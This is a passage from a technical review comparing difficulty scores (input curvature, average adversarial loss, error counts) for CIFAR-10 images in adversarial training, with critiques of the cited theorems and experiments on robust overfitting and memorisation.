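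To score single images, the researchers turned to the definition behind Feldman and Zhang's scores and asked how much the loss on an image $x$ changes if the model trains without it. Let $x'$ be the nearest other training image, at distance $d$, and let $H$ be the input Hessian at $x$ for the model that never saw $x$. If that model fits $x'$ well and its loss is flat around $x$, its loss on $x$ must be low too, so including $x$ can't have made much difference. A Taylor expansion gives

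$$\text{change in loss} \le C + Gd + \tfrac{3}{2}\|H\|_2\,d^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\rho\,d^3.$$

Here $G$ is the size of the loss gradient at $x'$, and $\rho$ limits how fast the Hessian changes. $C$ is the difference between the full model's loss on $x$ and the other model's loss on $x'$. This difference is small if both models fit their training images.

The argument gives a bound in terms of the spectral norm, but the published theorem uses the squared Frobenius norm instead. This substitution fails for small curvatures because the squared Frobenius norm can then be smaller than the spectral norm. For example, a Hessian whose only nonzero eigenvalue is 0.1 has a spectral norm of 0.1 and a squared Frobenius norm of 0.01. Either form of the bound shows that low curvature limits memorisation, but doesn't establish that high curvature causes it.

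Retraining a model without each image in turn would take too much computation, so the researchers removed the ten most copied images together and retrained. They tracked the full model's loss on each image minus the new model's loss, and compared this difference with the image's curvature under the new model. They report that the two roughly moved together until the end of training, when the curvature rose but the difference kept falling. This is weaker evidence that curvature indicates memorisation than they suggest. The full model has the lower loss, so a falling difference means that including the image matters more, and a good indicator of memorisation should rise as the difference falls. By their description, curvature did this only at the end. They also didn't compare this curvature with the number of copies, so it may predict copying no better than curvature under the full model does.

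### Average loss in adversarial training

For adversarial training, the best-tested difficulty scores use the loss. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attacked every training image in every epoch, recorded the loss and averaged it over the whole run. An image's difficulty is the share of the training set with a lower average loss, with ties counting half. An image that exceeds 45,000 of 50,000 images scores 0.9. (In the 2021 preprint, Liu and colleagues ran the scale the other way, with 0 for the hardest images and 1 for the easiest.)

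This score measures how slowly the network learns an image under attack. Counting the epochs in which the network misclassifies the image gives nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of about 0.95. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* used such a count to select hard images. It used gradient size only to measure how much attacks increase their difficulty.

Both studies trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or hardest CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the full test set. The accuracies below, in percent, come from *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

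| Training images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5 | 61.6 | 39.6 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6 | 19.9 | 8.7 |

The hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest for ordinary training, so they can't be mostly mislabelled or worthless. But adversarial training on them gave a robust accuracy below the 10 percent expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues found the same failure even when they trained for 600 epochs or changed the optimiser. Their networks showed robust overfitting when trained on 10,000 random images, but not when trained on the easiest ones. Larger perturbation budgets made the overfitting worse on both the random and the hardest images.

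They also trained a network on all 50,000 images and tracked the loss on ten groups of increasing difficulty. The loss fell first on the easy groups. Late in training, it fell fastest on the hard groups, while robust error on the test images rose. This timing alone wouldn't show that hard images cause robust overfitting, since curvature and gradient noise also rise after the learning rate falls. The experiments with separate subsets make the case much stronger.

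Removing the hard images is a more direct test. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports these accuracies, in percent:

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 51.8 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.3 | 49.7 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.7 | 53.4 |

Robust accuracy rose as the researchers removed up to about a fifth of the images, then fell as they removed more. The best share to remove depended on the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues, however, found that their networks still benefited from harder images if training stopped early, so they advise against simply removing these images. The results may differ because the studies measured robustness at different points in training.

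One experiment tests memorisation directly. Networks trained on all 50,000 images reached up to 100 percent robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest, while networks trained without those 5,000 got none of them right under attack. The 5,000 easiest images showed no such drop. This comparison is close to Feldman and Zhang's definition of memorisation, but applied to a group of images under attack. Randomly relabelling the easiest 5,000 images lowered robust accuracy on the test set, but relabelling the hardest 5,000 left it about the same, so their correct labels apparently contributed little to robustness.

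### Theorems about hard images

Liu and colleagues prove that hard images harm a linear classifier. They assume that the training images come from several groups. In group $k$, the centres of the two classes lie at distance $r_k$ on either side of the true boundary, so a smaller $r_k$ means harder images. A classifier trained only on group $l$ and tested on all groups with a budget $\epsilon$ has the error rate

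$$R(r_l, \epsilon) = \sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l) - \epsilon\big),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of test images in group $k$ and $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $a$. The function $g$ measures how closely the learned direction matches the true one, and it increases with $r_l$. Training on harder images therefore gives a higher error rate.

By the formula, the disadvantage of training on hard images grows with the attack budget $\epsilon$ only up to a point, although a corollary says it always grows. If a test group has $r_k = 4$, and $g$ is 0.25 after training on hard images and 0.5 after training on easy ones, the error rates are 16 and 2 percent without an attack, 50 and 16 percent at $\epsilon = 1$, and 98 and 84 percent at $\epsilon = 3$. The gap widens from 14 to 34 percentage points and then shrinks back to 14, because a strong enough attack makes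 both classifiers misclassify most images.

The linear model also can't explain why adversarial training fails on images that work well for ordinary training. Another theorem in the paper shows that, in this model, both kinds of training end with the same direction, so the budget matters only at test time.

For nonlinear networks, Liu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which the output changes with the image. Let $\sigma^2$ measure how unpredictable the labels are, $h$ the smallest change in output that an attack can cause on a training image, and $C$ the training error under attack. With $n$ images of $m$ values each and $b$ parameters, the bound is roughly

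$$\frac{\gamma}{128}\sqrt{\frac{nm}{c\,b\log(4WJ/\gamma)}}, \qquad \gamma = \sigma^2 + h^2 - C.$$

The constants $c$, $W$ and $J$ describe the data and the space of possible weights. The bound applies only when $\gamma$ is positive, which happens once the network fits its training labels more closely than they can be predicted from the images. A fit this close requires the network's output to change steeply between similar images. Harder images and larger budgets raise the bound.

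The direction of this result is plausible, but the bound is tiny. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 11 million parameters, $\gamma = 1$ and $c = 1$, it is about 0.01 even without the logarithm, which would normally lower it further. A large Lipschitz constant also shows only that the network is steep somewhere, not necessarily near the test images. The researchers estimated upper limits on the constant for trained networks, and the limit was 39 times as high after adversarial training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest. This is consistent with the theory, but such upper limits can be very loose.

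*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* also proves that adding hard images lowers robust accuracy. But it assumes that hard images contain no features that survive an attack on new data, so the theorem mostly restates this assumption.

### Cost, stability and use

| Score | What it measures | Main test | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian norm in H-SAT | current parameter curvature | agreement with the exact norm | about 50% more training time |
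| Garg and colleagues | average squared input curvature | memorisation and corrupted labels | 11 gradients per image in each measured epoch |
| Liu and colleagues | average loss under attack | effect on robust overfitting | almost none, but needs a completed run |
| *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* | errors accumulated over training | removal of images and memorisation | almost none, but needs a completed run |

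Adversarial training already computes the loss on every attacked image, so recording it takes little extra work. Average input curvature takes much more computation because it requires gradient calculations beyond the one per image that an ordinary update needs. Garg and colleagues measured it every fourth epoch on ImageNet to save computation. Neither average loss nor average curvature is available at the start of a first training run, when a curriculum needs it. H-SAT's norm and P-SAT's probability gap are available at any time because they use only the current weights.

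Loss-based scores are also more stable. Rescaling the weights without changing the network's outputs can change how images rank by the norm of the parameter Hessian, but it doesn't change their losses or input Hessians. Liu and colleagues compared rankings from different networks by the average difference in an image's score. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33 (the paper gives 0.375). Rankings from a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet differed by 0.03 to 0.04, and rankings from repeated runs of one network differed by less than 0.02.

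These small differences may not apply to attacked images. The paper says that the comparison used PGD, but it reports a difference of 0.0189 between repeated runs of a ResNet-18, the same figure it gives elsewhere for clean images. There, repeated runs under PGD differed by 0.0857. Rankings on clean and attacked images differed by 0.17, so a score measured on clean images is only a partial substitute for one measured under attack.

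Loss-based scores have also proved useful in training. Liu and colleagues weighted each image by the probability the network gave its correct label under attack, which reduces the influence of hard images. In a fast form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.5 to 46.2 percent. Training partly on the network's own past predictions instead of the given labels raised it to 51.2 percent, but that method also changes the targets for easy images, so the gain can't be credited entirely to avoiding hard ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a WideResNet on additional images for five epochs, weighting raised robust accuracy from 55.5 to 56.4 percent.

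An earlier method did the opposite, giving more weight to images that PGD could break in few steps. Other researchers later defeated it with attacks designed for it. "Easy to attack" and "slow to learn" are different properties, and in this case they led to opposite training rules.

None of these studies compares the Hessian spectral norm with the loss as difficulty scores on the same adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues considered comparing their score with others based on the distance to the decision boundary, but called such a comparison subjective and left it out. The comparison between H-SAT and P-SAT doesn't show which score measures difficulty better, because the two methods also used different schedules and H-SAT relied on a rough estimate of the norm.

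In principle, curvature could provide information that the loss does not. For a two-class ReLU network, the norm of the input Hessian depends on the gradient of the raw score as well as on the loss. To test whether this gradient helps identify hard images, researchers would have to average the loss and the curvature over the same epochs and attacks. Comparing an averaged loss with a single curvature measurement would mostly test the effect of averaging.
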